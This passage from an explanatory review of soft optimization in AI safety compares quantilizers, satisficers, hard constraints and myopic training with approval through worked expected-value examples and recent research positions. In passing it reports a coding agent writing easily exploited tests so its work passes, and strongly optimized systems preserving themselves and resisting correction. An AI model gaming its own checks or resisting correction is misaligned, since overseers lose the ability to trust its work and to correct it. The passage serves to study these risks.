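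Suppose an agent will face many choices like the running example, and that d is worth −1,000 in 5 per cent of them and 5 in the rest. An agent that always detects a harmful d and plays c instead earns 4.85 on average. If it misses one in ten harmful cases, its average falls to −0.16. A cruder agent that refuses any action with a probability below 5 per cent under π0 always plays c and earns 2. A designer who expects the correction to fail this often should choose the cruder agent, even though the other agent's calculations would not support such restraint.

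Expected value can therefore justify a soft rule, but it does not justify randomizing. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 has an expected value of −2.7 in this example because it plays d one time in ten. A designer might still sample because it is easier, as with best-of-n sampling from a language model.

### Positions in 2025 and 2026

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) do not expect the benefits of satisficers or quantilizers to justify the losses, because these rules restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, whether or not the proxy is faulty. They do not measure the losses, but the running example shows how they could arise. Suppose an agent faces 100 such choices and the proxy is exact in 99 of them. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 gives up 2.7 in each of those 99. It does better than a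 maximizer overall only if d is worth less than about −295 in the remaining case.

For ordinary errors, that supports their judgement. But their report is about harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly, which could easily outweigh the lost performance. A quantilizer that played d one time in ten would not adequately protect against such harms either.

Shah and colleagues discuss two alternatives:

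- **Minimax regret.** Training prepares the agent for whichever situation leaves it the most room for improvement. They expect the purest versions to be costly too, but think that researchers may be able to reduce the cost.
- **Myopic training with approval.** The agent learns nothing from results beyond a short horizon, and an overseer rewards plans that look sensible. If a coding agent writes both the tests and the code, ordinary training can reward it for writing tests that are easy to exploit. Myopic training separates the two steps, and the overseer judges whether the tests look useful.

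They note that the approaches they discuss have generally not been tested in frontier systems, with myopic training with approval as the notable exception. This method changes what the agent optimizes rather than how strongly, so it is not soft optimization in the usual sense. They add that its benefits are hard to demonstrate, because it helps most with problems that overseers would not notice.

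Maier and colleagues argue for limiting the optimization of general-purpose AI because strong optimization favours systems that preserve themselves and resist correction, so passing the breaking point could be irreversible. They propose stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity so that it cannot be optimized further. If they are right about irreversibility, stopping only after true value falls would be too late. But nobody can be sure that a margin is large enough without locating the breaking point in advance.

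Marklund and colleagues (2026) are closer to the stopgap view. They recommend constraining a capable agent that has a fixed objective, but note that this also limits the value it can produce. They suggest that agents instead keep learning what people want while they operate, by receiving feedback and asking about outcomes they are unsure of.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* stresses that a limit guarantees only what it directly controls. For instance, a cap on how much someone may edit a prompt does not cap how much the model's behaviour changes. The paper adds that a hard constraint can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than regularization. In the running example, if someone discovers that d is worth −10, banning d and playing c is worth 2, while the best quantilizer is worth 1.40.
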